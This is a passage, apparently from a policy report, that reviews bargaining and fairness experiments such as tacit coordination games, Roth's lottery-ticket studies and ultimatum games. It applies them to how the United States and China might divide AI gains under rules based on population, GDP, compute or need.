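*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) introduces a game that resembles bargaining more closely than choosing between X and Y does. Two players see a grid with a base for each player and discs worth various amounts of money. Each secretly claims some discs. If they both claim even one disc, neither gets anything. Otherwise, both keep what they claimed.

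The simplest games had two discs. In some, one disc lay near each base, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In others, the positions gave no such hint. The table shows the average share of the available money that players would earn if matched at random.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | No hint from position |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
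| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The hint still helped when the discs were worth 6 and 5, and helped somewhat when they were worth 8 and 3. At 10 and 1, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. An arbitrary clue can apparently settle who gets more when the shares are nearly equal, but not when one side would get nearly everything.

Later experiments on the same table tested what weakens the clue. One compared games in which the players want different outcomes with games in which one player earns more whatever happens, so the payoffs are unequal but the players' interests don't conflict. Agreement was more common in the second kind even when the payoffs were 17 and 4, so conflict does more harm than inequality. Another experiment hid some of the disc values, so that players did not know whether their interests clashed. Players who knew only their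 own values took the nearby disc less often than players who knew that they were in conflict. Rival states know little about what AI resources are worth to each other, and they can't count on that ignorance to make a clue more persuasive.

Governments decide through committees, which may help them settle on the obvious division. Sitzia and Zheng (2019) had groups of two play some of these games and found that the groups chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close.

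### When the players can negotiate openly

In 2014, Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui directly tested Schelling's view of open talks by letting players revise their claims for 90 seconds while watching each other's screens update. The players rarely wasted any of the available money. Among the divisions that used all of it, they looked for the least unequal. The positions of the discs affected who got the larger share only when several divisions were equally good by both standards. Isoni and colleagues conclude that arbitrary clues may have only a secondary effect on open bargaining.

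In open talks, a division's effect on the payoffs matters more than any river or label that marks it out. An equal split has the advantage of standing out for its payoffs, but this makes it hard to tell whether people choose it because they expect others to or because they like equality.

One-way communication can help one side get the division it prefers. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players could coordinate so that one earned 600 points and the other 200, but each wanted the 600. Without messages, they reached a given player's preferred outcome 19 percent of the time. When that player could first send a nonbinding message, they reached it 96 percent of the time. A state that publicly proposes a rule before its rival has one ready might gain a similar advantage, but the rival can usually reply, which the second player in the experiment could not do.

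### Equal tickets or equal money

"Split it equally" is ambiguous when there are two ways to measure what each side gets. The economist Alvin Roth and several colleagues studied this problem in a series of experiments.

In an experiment described in Roth (1986), *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, two players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a cash prize, but the two players have different prizes. If they do not agree in time, neither gets anything. Roth explains that he used tickets because each player can end up with only the prize or nothing, so attitudes to risk cannot affect the bargaining. Nash's solution is then 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whoever knows about them.

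In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), Roth and Malouf review their first experiment, from 1979. Players bargained anonymously through computer terminals, exchanging messages and offers, over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning that player's own prize. In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. An equal split of the tickets would give the players average winnings of $0.63 and $1.88. Equal average winnings, about $0.94 each, would require giving 75 tickets to the player with the smaller prize and 25 to the other.

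Players with the smaller prize got about 49 tickets on average when each player knew only their own prize, and about 67 when both players knew both prizes. Roth reports that the agreements in the second case tended to cluster around two divisions, equal tickets and equal money, and the average falls between them.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, set out to learn whose information mattered. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, so equal money required a 20:80 division, worth $4 to each on average. The experimenters varied which players knew both prizes. They also varied whether this was common knowledge. In half the games, shared instructions told both players who would learn what. In the other half, players heard only that their opponent might or might not know both prizes. Lecture slides titled *Nash Bargaining* give the rates at which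 talks failed:

| Who knew both prizes | Where agreements clustered | Failed talks, common knowledge | Failed talks, no common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | Equal tickets | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | Equal tickets | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | Equal tickets and equal money | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | Equal tickets and equal money | 17% | 26% |

Equal money became a focal point only if the $5 player, who stood to gain from it, knew both prizes. A second plausible rule did not by itself cause many more failures. Talks failed 17 percent of the time when it was common knowledge that both players knew the prizes, compared with 14 percent when neither knew.

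The main problem was uncertainty about what the other side knew. Talks failed most often, 33 percent of the time, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and the $5 player could not be sure whether the $20 player knew. The $5 player would ask for more tickets because the prizes were unequal, and the $20 player would doubt that they were. The doubt was honest, but the $5 player could not tell it from a bargaining trick.

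When it was not common knowledge who knew what, players with the $5 prize who knew both prizes got better terms in the deals they reached. But more of their talks failed, so they gained nothing overall from the extra information.

### A checklist for an obvious rule

The experiments suggest four questions to ask about any rule that two governments might both find obvious:

1. Does it have few rivals that are just as simple?
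2. Can both sides calculate it from public data?
3. Does it give the same answer when someone describes the good differently?
4. Is there a precedent for it?

In a 1992 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden dealt two players four cards each from a pack of aces and twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and each player wrote down how much of it to demand. When each held two aces, an equal split and a split in proportion to aces both gave £5 each, and 95 percent of players asked for that amount. When one held three aces and the other held one, about half of the players asked for £5. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50, as the proportional rule implies, but 12 percent of those with three aces asked for £7.50. Another 24 percent of those with three aces asked for £6, a round number between the amounts the two rules gave them.

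States dividing the gains from AI would hold unequal amounts of resources such as chips, data and skilled researchers. Equal shares would then be one obvious division, and shares in proportion to contribution would be another. Equality is also ambiguous, because shares could be equal per country or per person. These two rules are about equally simple but would give China very different amounts.

Equal division may also become less attractive if it wastes something. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* notes that in most experiments where equal money was a strong focal point, dividing the money equally also used up everything available. Roth and Malouf tested a game in which equality was wasteful. One player could receive at most 60 percent of the tickets for that player's prize and the other at most 30 percent, so exact equality meant giving up half of the first player's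 chances. In 17 of 19 games, the players agreed on 60 and 30. An equal limit on compute might meet the same resistance if it left one country's data centers idle with no gain in safety.

The second question, about public data, also concerns who controls the data. In Crawford's summary of Roth's results, players preferred to equalize money, then tickets, but could only use a rule they could calculate from shared information. In the games where only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the $20 prize. Many $5 players complained that they suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for equal tickets because they had no other rule to propose.

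If a rule depended on the number of chips in secret data centers, a government that expected to lose by it could refuse to let inspectors in. Even an equal split requires counting the total, so two countries could more easily halve a new and visible sum, such as the revenue from a joint fund, than all the compute they already own.

Nydegger and Owen showed in 1975 how much the choice of unit matters. Ten pairs of students were asked to split a dollar, and all split it evenly. Ten other pairs had to divide 60 poker chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. All ten gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that both got 40 cents. When Roth and Malouf ran a similar game in which players knew only the value of their own chips, the players mostly took equal numbers of chips.

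Not every unit has this effect. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 experiment in which players knew how many chips were in each other's prize but not what those chips were worth in money. They ignored the chips and divided the lottery tickets evenly. Appeals to money seem to have been credible because money, unlike the chips, had a meaning outside the laboratory.

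AI resources can be measured in several meaningful units, and a split that is equal in one can be unequal in another. Suppose two states each receive 50,000 identical AI chips, but electricity costs one of them twice as much. That state can afford less computing with the same number of chips. An agreement that named its unit in advance would also have to work as technology changed, since a division by number of chips would give different shares of computing once one side made faster ones.

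Precedent has the most direct experimental support. Roth and Schoumaker had players with prizes of $40 and $10 bargain 25 times over lottery tickets for those prizes. For the first 15 rounds, two groups unknowingly played against a computer, which held one group to roughly equal money and the other to equal tickets. Players in a third group bargained with each other from the start. In the last ten rounds, everyone faced human opponents and could see how those opponents had recently behaved. When players reached a deal, the $40 players got an average of 27 percent of the tickets in the equal-money group, 50 percent in the equal-tickets group and 43 percent in the third group.

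The differences did not fade over the ten rounds, because players who expected a certain split kept meeting opponents who expected it too. Talks failed 9 times out of 50 in each of the two trained groups and 15 times out of 50 in the third, but with only ten players per group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Binmore and three co-authors extended the idea in *Focal points and bargaining* (1993) by conditioning different groups to use four different bargaining solutions.

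An early deal between the United States and China over something small, such as the revenue from chip sales, could shape what both countries expect from a much larger deal. If they realize this, they may fight over the small deal as if the large one depended on it.

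## What do people treat as fair when they divide money?

When two players in a laboratory split money equally, each may do so because the other expects it or because they like equality. Economists study the second motive with two simple games.

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse. If people cared only about money, proposers in both games would keep nearly everything, and responders would accept any positive amount.

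### Low offers and refusals

In ultimatum games, real proposers offer more, and real responders refuse more often, than purely self-interested players would. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and responders refused 16 percent of offers. In industrialized countries, responders tend to regard offers below 20 to 30 percent as unfair.

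A proposer might offer 40 percent only to avoid a refusal. In the dictator game, the other person cannot refuse. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with Norwegian 15-year-olds. Each had earned 50 kroner (about $5) and was matched anonymously with someone who had earned the same. Each then decided how to divide the pair's 100 kroner. On average they gave the other person less than half, but closer to half than to nothing, so fear of refusal does not explain all of the generosity.

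Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed an influential explanation of the refusals in 1999. In their model, a person who ends up with less than someone else suffers a loss equal to the gap times α, a number that measures how much that person dislikes being behind. A responder offered a share *s* is behind by 1 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*), while refusing is worth zero. The responder therefore refuses any share below

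α/(1 + 2α).

If α is 0.5, the threshold is 25 percent. The threshold never exceeds 50 percent, however large α is, so nobody in the model refuses an equal split.

This formula does not include the total amount of money, so it predicts that a responder who would refuse 10 percent of $10 would also refuse 10 percent of $10 million, which is hard to believe. List, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, tested this prediction in villages in northeast India with sums from 20 rupees to 20,000 rupees, which was several months' pay. They designed the experiment to produce many low offers, which are otherwise too rare to study. As the stakes rose, responders refused the same percentage less often, and the refusal rate approached zero.

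This suggests that a sense of fairness may not protect the weaker side when the prize is enormous. In the race model, if the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning, racing is worth about 16 units to China. If the United States offered China 5 percent of the 10,000 units, China would get 500 units by accepting, and a government that behaved like the villagers would accept.

But a responder in the laboratory gets only one offer, and refusing it does nothing but punish the proposer, whereas a government can refuse in the hope of a better offer later. A government may also be much less sure what it would lose by refusing, because it doesn't know how the AI race would end. The Indian result therefore shows that people are less willing to insist on fairness when doing so costs them more money, but it is weak evidence of where a long negotiation between governments would end.

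The size of an acceptable offer also depends on where people live. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly 60 percent. People offered more in societies that traded more in markets and whose livelihoods depended more on cooperation, while individual traits such as age or wealth predicted little. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, responders often refused offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift there puts the recipient in the giver's debt. Countries offered free access to American or Chinese AI might also worry about becoming indebted.

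The meta-analysis *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2004) found that responders behave differently across regions of the world but proposers do not. Standard measures of national culture mostly did not explain the differences. If that pattern holds in diplomacy, negotiators may make offers that would be accepted at home and be surprised when a foreign government refuses them.

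### When someone has earned the money

In most of these games the experimenter supplies the money, so neither player has done anything to deserve it, and an equal split is the natural choice under almost any view of fairness. The gains from AI would come from years of spending and research, and the countries that did most of it would point to their larger contribution.

In 2007, Alexander Cappelen and several colleagues studied how people divide money earned partly through choice and partly through luck, in an experiment that Almås and colleagues describe. Students first chose how much to invest, and the experimenters then gave each investment a rate of return that the student could not control. The students then paired up, and each proposed a division of the pair's total earnings. A coin flip decided whose proposal would count.

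Suppose one player invests 200 and quadruples it to 800, while the other invests 100 and doubles it to 200. Three views of fairness give the first player different shares of the total of 1,000:

| View | What may justify a larger share | First player's share |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Nothing | 500 |
| Meritocratic | Investing more | 667 |
| Libertarian | Investing more or having better luck | 800 |

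Cappelen's group found a substantial number of students with each view. The disagreement therefore goes deeper than self-interest, and a simple model shows how the two combine. Leaving aside concern for efficiency, Almås and colleagues suppose that a person who gets *y* out of a total *X*, and who thinks *m* would be fair, wants to maximize

*y* − β(*y* − *m*)²/2*X*,

where β measures how much the person cares about fairness. The best choice is *y* = *m* + *X*/β. If β is 10, each person wants their fair share plus a tenth of the total.

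If the first player is a meritocrat and the second an egalitarian, both with a β of 10, the first wants 767 and the second wants 600. Together they want 1,367 out of 1,000. Greed accounts for 200 of the excess. The other 167 would remain even if both players asked only for what they thought was fair.

Rival states could easily end up in the same position. The United States could point to what its companies invested in chips and research. China could reply that much of the American lead came from luck, such as being home to the largest internet companies when modern AI arrived. An egalitarian could name a share without judging these claims, but a meritocrat would first have to decide how much of each to believe, and people tend to believe whichever claim favors them.

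### Luck, effort and waste

To separate views of fairness from greed, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) asked Americans and Norwegians to divide money between two strangers. The strangers had both done a small job online, and then one received $6 and the other nothing. A member of the public, acting as an impartial spectator, could leave the result alone or move any amount from one worker to the other.

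Some spectators learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. For a third group, a lottery also picked the winner, but the loser received only $1 for every $2 the spectators took from the winner.

The study measured the inequality each spectator left as the gap between the two workers' incomes divided by their total income. The result is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for a split of $4.50 and $1.50, and 0 for equal pay. Americans left more inequality than Norwegians in all three groups. When productivity rather than luck decided the winner, inequality rose by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. Making redistribution wasteful had no significant effect on the Americans and only a weak one on the Norwegians.

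Norway and the United States have similar shares of meritocrats. They differ mainly in that the United States has more libertarians and Norway has more egalitarians.

In 2018, the same group used the Gallup World Poll to run the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Those countries have about 80 percent of the world's population. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) reports draft results in which the average effect on inequality was 0.26 for merit and only 0.05 for waste. The table shows where three of the 60 countries rank, from 1 for the country whose participants left the least inequality in place to 60 for the one whose participants left the most.

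| How the winner got the $6 | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 28 | 60 | 58 |
| Better performance | 57 | 58 | 36 |
| Luck, with wasteful redistribution | 26 | 59 | 58 |

When the winner earned the money, American and Chinese spectators made similar choices, and both were among the most willing in the world to let the winner keep a large share. Chinese spectators also left more inequality in place than those of any other country when the winner was just lucky, while Americans were near the middle. Whether the money was earned or won by luck made less difference in India and China than anywhere else.

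The draft is six years old, but later accounts agree with it. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) conclude that countries disagree mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair, and that the meritocratic view is most common in the West. The final paper appeared in September 2026. A press release about it, AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit*, adds that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway (*Which inequalities do people think are okay*) that a follow-up study found Chinese five-year-olds almost as accepting of inequality caused by luck as Chinese adults.

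*Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) seems to contradict this. It describes a comparison of China, the United States and Germany in which Chinese respondents, like Americans, considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. Their support for government redistribution was as high as in Germany. By contrast, *Not My Money to Touch* (2023), a survey experiment with a nationally representative Chinese sample, found views that depart from the meritocratic pattern. *Fair or Unfair*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that the difference between luck and merit mattered in Shanghai, but less than in Norway.

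Part of the conflict may come from the task the researchers gave people. The 60-country study classifies anyone who lets a lottery winner keep the money as a libertarian. But a person might think the winner did not deserve the $6 and still feel that a stranger should not take it away, or that doing so is the government's job. If Chinese participants reasoned this way, Chinese opinion would be less unusual than it appears in the rankings.

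If public opinion mattered to a deal, these results would support shares based on contribution, the one principle on which American and Chinese spectators clearly resemble each other. They don't show that China would let a lucky American winner keep nearly everything, because the spectators were dividing $6 between two strangers and none of the money was their own.

The finding that waste has little effect on redistribution is also hard to apply to governments. Spectators kept redistributing even when half of the money was lost in the transfer, but they were dividing other people's money. Roth and Malouf's players would have had to give up some of their own chance of winning to make the outcome equal, and they nearly always refused. Governments, like these players, would be giving up something of their own.

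### Claims that outlast the money behind them

So far, both people have accepted the total. In real disputes, the parties often have earlier claims that add up to more than there is to divide. If two business partners expected $200 and $100 but only $240 is left, at least one of them will get less than expected.

In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) had people bargain over money after their earlier claims had become impossible to meet in full. Those claims still affected the whole negotiation, including the opening offers, the concessions, the length of the talks and whether the two sides agreed at all. In standard bargaining theory they should have no influence, because they change neither the amount available nor what each side gets if talks fail. Gächter and Riedl call such a claim a "moral property right" because it influenced bargainers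 independently of what they legally owned.

Governments would bring many claims of this kind to a negotiation over AI. Americans might think their country had earned its companies' lead, and would probably still think so if an agreement to slow down erased it. Poorer countries have heard for years that AI will benefit all of humanity, and could treat that as a promise. Several formulas can divide an amount that is too small to meet every claim, but all of them need a list of claims, and the Gächter and Riedl result suggests negotiators would fight hard over what goes on it.

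The experiment also suggests a reason to negotiate early, besides the insurance that an early deal provides. Negotiators have fewer old claims to overcome if neither country has grown used to a particular share.

### Do diplomats play the same way?

Students and villagers do not negotiate treaties, and theories of international bargaining generally assume that the people who do are coolly self-interested. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2024) criticize many such theories for not explaining where preferences over outcomes come from, and cite a warning that a convenient assumption can become a belief about how the world works.

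In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) had 102 senior figures from politics and business play the ultimatum game. They averaged 21 years of experience in international diplomacy or strategy. According to UC Merced's *Study: Real-World Negotiators Bargain More Fairly*, they included former members of Congress and top US cabinet officials. The 102 players made higher offers than students and members of the public did, and were more likely to refuse low ones. Time on the job explained part of the difference, according to UC San Diego's *Seasoned policymakers drive the fairest bargain of all*.

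LeVeck and colleagues infer that global agreements on trade and climate will depend partly on whether countries see them as equitable. That is a lot to draw from a game with a modest prize, particularly since refusals nearly vanish at high stakes. But these players had learned to bargain in high-stakes negotiations, and they still refused more often than students did. LeVeck's explanation is that a career in high-level negotiation teaches people to make fair offers and turn down poor ones because doing so gets them better results. If so, the refusals are as much tactical as principled, but a government making a low offer would face them either way.

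It is also possible that people who demand more get promoted more. And we cannot infer how Chinese officials would play from the results of a largely American group.

Future business leaders accept more inequality than the public when they divide other people's money. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking*, gave 271 MBA students at Cornell University the same kind of $6 decision. After a lottery, the students left inequality of 0.43, compared with 0.29 in representative American samples, so the winner kept about 71 percent of the money instead of 65. When performance decided the winner, the figures were 0.61 and 0.57. The students also cared about waste, and left 0.21 more inequality when redistribution destroyed half of the money transferred. The same loss barely affects the general public's choices.

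Only about 10 percent of the MBA students were egalitarians, and 44 percent fitted none of the three standard views. Many in this last group took more from lottery winners than from people who had performed better, but let both keep a premium. *Just Cheap Talk* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) likewise places most people between the pure positions, and finds that high stakes hardly change the views people express. Together with the results from the Indian villages, this suggests that people's idea of a fair share stays the same as the sums grow, but they become less willing to pay for it.

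Governments decide as groups, which may further weaken the motive to be fair. In a 1998 experiment by Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv, groups of three offered less in the ultimatum game than individuals did, and were willing to accept less. Results from dictator games are mixed. One study found that pairs leaned toward their more generous member, and a later one found that teams of three were more selfish than individuals. Unlike many governments, none of these groups had to persuade a legislature or win an election.

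Individual leaders may still matter. *Fair is Fair* (2015) combines a bargaining experiment with archival research on diplomacy among Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. People who gave more weight to others' interests made less use of their bargaining power, which helped them avoid failed talks. But when the other side was persistently selfish, they became just as tough. A generous opening offer from Washington or Beijing might therefore depend on who was in office, and the generosity might not last through a few rounds of hard bargaining.

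Hostility between countries could also limit whom people think they owe fairness to. Almås and colleagues review experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone in which people who had suffered more from war favored more equal shares for members of their own group but not for outsiders. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) links how widely people's altruism extends to how widely their trust does. Americans and Chinese who would willingly split $6 between two strangers may feel differently about splitting the gains from AI with each other.

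Voters' views of what is fair can shift with what they think will happen. Fabre (2025) found in *Public International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* that people became more supportive of global policies when they saw them as likely. If both governments already treated a division as the probable outcome, it might gain public support for that reason alone.

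## What share would each country get under the simplest rules?

The simplest allocation rules require only one statistic per country, such as its population or the size of its economy. Under these rules, the American share ranges from zero, if the gains are divided by need, to 72 percent, if they are divided by installed compute.

Most figures in the table below are for 2025, but the European Union's shares of population and of output at purchasing power are estimates for 2026. The shares of population and of output at purchasing power come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Shares of output at market exchange rates are each country's GDP divided by the world total of $118.2 trillion in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The EU's GDP of $21.2 trillion comes from World Bank data in Trading Economics' *European Union*.

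The newest estimate of compute, dated October 27, 2026, is from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The EU had 4 percent, according to July 2025 data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). India officially counted 38,000 AI chips in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, so India's share is well under 1 percent.

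The last column shows how the two rivals would divide the total if nobody else had a share.

| Rule (shares in percent) | US | China | India | EU | Rest of world | US : China alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 : 50 |
| One share per UN member | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 84.5 | 50 : 50 |
| Population | 4.3 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 20 : 80 |
| GDP at market rates | 26.0 | 16.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 36.1 | 61 : 39 |
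| GDP at purchasing power | 14.6 | 19.6 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 43.7 | 43 : 57 |
| Installed compute | 72 | 10 | under 1 | 4 | 14 | 88 : 12 |
| Need (gap below world average income) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 | none |

Some of these shares are too small for a deal that divides all the gains. In the Forethought model with 70:30 odds, the United States would rather race than accept less than 6.3 percent of the total. Dividing the gains by world population would give it 4.3 percent, and giving each UN member an equal share would give it 0.5 percent. Either rule could still be used to divide a modest common fund, because the United States would not have to give up its chance of winning the race to take part.

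The value of a percentage share also depends on how much money is being divided. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* argues that governments can share AI's gains only if they can observe and collect them, since much of the value may end up as lower prices, private profits or income booked abroad. If countries owed a percentage of their AI tax revenue to a common fund, a government could reduce its payment by cutting the tax.

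### Counting states

An equal split would not require the United States and China to agree on which of them is richer, more inventive or more deserving, a judgment neither government would accept. Each could also tell its public that the other got no more. Half is more than China would get if the gains were divided by compute, and more than the United States would get if they were divided by population.

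An equal split depends on first deciding who takes part. Giving half each to the United States and China would leave nothing for the other 191 UN members, which have 78 percent of the world's people. The choice of the two leading powers is also debatable, because the United States and China clearly lead in compute, but the EU's economy is larger than China's at market exchange rates. An equal three-way split that included the EU would be no harder to explain.

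Supporters of one share per UN member can appeal to sovereign equality, the principle in the UN Charter that all states have the same legal standing. They can argue that every state is free to refuse a treaty, so every state should get the same for signing it. Small states would gain the most. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

Counting governments also rewards countries for staying separate. The EU gets 14 percent because each of its 27 members has its own seat, but a single European federation would get 0.5 percent. Taiwan has no seat, although the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The rule is meant to avoid argument, but it would start with a dispute over sovereignty, because Beijing would say that China's share already covers Taiwan and Taipei would disagree.

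### Counting people

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. They base this on human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where a person is born, the shared knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy.

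One example is the obstetric forceps. A family of London barber-surgeons developed the tool in the early 1600s and kept it secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies elsewhere died in births it could have made safer. The case is compelling partly because the family would have lost only its advantage over competitors by sharing the design, whereas an owner who shares chips no longer has them.

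If a person's country of birth is a matter of luck, an equal share for each person is a natural place to start. Proposals about space resources and demands for equal emissions per person have started there too. India and other populous poor countries would gain the most under this rule, and China would get four fifths of what goes to the two rivals. However, the claim that everyone should benefit does not imply that everyone should get the same amount, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not propose a formula.

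Negotiators would still have to decide whether to pay governments or people. Paying 17.5 percent to the Chinese government would strengthen the Chinese state, while paying the same sum directly to Chinese citizens might not, and the US government would care about the difference. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to use a fixed census date or update the population figures regularly. Regular updates would move money toward countries with growing populations.

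A rule based on need sends the gains where they would do the most good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite World Bank figures showing that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day and that over a billion people lack essential goods and services. But which countries receive a share depends on how need is defined. The IMF classes 58 countries as low-income developing countries, which have 20 percent of the world's people and 4.5 percent of its output. India is not among them, so it would get nothing if only those countries qualified, although its average income is less than half the world average.

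The table instead measures how far each country's income falls below the world average. India has 18.2 percent of the world's people and 8.2 percent of its output at purchasing power parity, a shortfall of 10 points. The shortfalls of all below-average countries add up to about 33 points, so India's share is roughly 30 percent. China gets nothing because its share of output is larger than its share of people. At market exchange rates, China would get a small share because it has 17.5 percent of the people and 16.6 percent of the output.

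Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their argument from human rights weakens as people's needs are met and eventually stops applying. It therefore supports a guaranteed minimum better than it supports a rule for dividing all the gains. Dividing by need would give the United States nothing and China little or nothing, so the two governments might accept that rule for part of the gains but are unlikely to accept it for all of them.

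### Counting output

Governments that favor dividing the gains by GDP can argue that larger economies contribute more to those gains, pay more of the cost of international institutions and have more to lose from a bad agreement. A GDP rule also requires choosing an exchange rate, and that choice determines whether the United States or China gets more.

Market exchange rates are the rates at which people trade currencies. Purchasing-power rates adjust for differences in prices, so that a haircut in Delhi counts for as much as the same haircut in New York. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, a comparison of prices around the world, found that high prices make North America's share of world GDP nearly ten percentage points larger at market rates than at purchasing-power rates, and rich countries' combined share nearly sixteen points larger.

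Indian officials have argued for comparing countries at purchasing power instead. *The World in PPP* (2026), from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers (EAC-PM), does this and ranks the United States second to China. The measure also raises India's own share from 3.3 to 8.2 percent.

As Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition*, computing equipment costs about the same everywhere and makes up most of the cost of building an AI data center. Market rates therefore give a better idea of how many chips a country can afford, while purchasing power shows how much people can buy with their money at home. An American negotiator could reasonably defend market rates for dividing chips, and a Chinese negotiator purchasing power for dividing cash.

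They could also blend the two measures of GDP. The IMF's formula for its members' quotas, which help determine votes and access to loans, includes a GDP measure weighted 60 percent to market rates and 40 percent to purchasing power. The same blend would give the United States 21.4 percent and China 17.8 percent, or 55:45 between them. That is close to an even split, but countries would have to negotiate to arrive at those weights.

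GDP figures are public, but governments produce them. When Nigeria updated its statistics to include more of the digital and informal economy, its estimated GDP for 2019 rose by 40.8 percent, according to the IMF. Nigeria had sound technical reasons for the change, but if shares of a large fund depended on GDP, every government would have a reason to look for revisions that would raise its GDP figure.

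### Counting chips

Dividing the gains by installed compute takes nothing from anyone. Supporters can argue that the owners bought the machines, took the risk and already have the engineers and power to run them, so the rule causes no disruption. The United States gets far more than any other country under this rule, and India, with 18 percent of the world's people, gets almost nothing.

China's share depends heavily on what counts as Chinese compute, so the rule is less objective than it looks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of Europe's place in AI, uses the same database but measures the electricity the chips draw. The Federal Reserve adds up known computing clusters in each country.

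| What to count | China's share |
|---|---|
| Computing power that Chinese companies own, end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Compute that has ended up in China since 2022 | about 10% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, measured by electricity | about 11% |
| Known AI clusters located in China, July 2025 | about 18% |

The last figure comes from a sample covering only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and the Federal Reserve regards its Chinese numbers as lower bounds. If Chinese chips do less work per unit of electricity, that would explain the gap between 5 and 11 percent, because China's share would be higher when analysts count watts instead of calculations.

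The ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Beijing would have to acknowledge those chips to claim a share for them.

If gains are divided by computing power, each country's share depends on whether a data center is credited to its owner, its host or its tenant. An American company might pay for the chips, a Gulf country supply the land and power, and a tenant from somewhere else decide what to run. Counting by owner would favor the United States, where five companies hold over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, while counting by host would help countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Neither method would credit China for the computing power its companies rent abroad.

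Any count of compute soon goes out of date. New capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, about 60 percent of all existing compute would be less than a year old. Countries would rush to install chips before signing a treaty that froze shares at that date, and they would keep rushing if the treaty updated the shares afterward.

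### Paying for contribution

In the Gallup experiment, both American and Chinese spectators let better performers keep a large share. A rule that rewards contribution would therefore have support in both countries, and its defenders can also argue that it encourages further investment. But AI depends on investment, research, data, chips and energy, and a different country can claim to lead in each.

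The United States leads in investment. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 96:4, according to Stanford figures cited by the website *US vs China*. These figures leave out government money, which is important in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. A critic could object that investors already receive the profits, so giving a country a larger share for its investment would reward the same spending twice.

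Each side can choose a measure of research that favors it. According to BestHub's summary of the Stanford report, China leads in papers, citations and total patents, while the United States produces more AI models and more high-impact patents. Research is also hard to assign to one country, since both contribute when a scientist trained in Beijing makes a discovery at a company in California.

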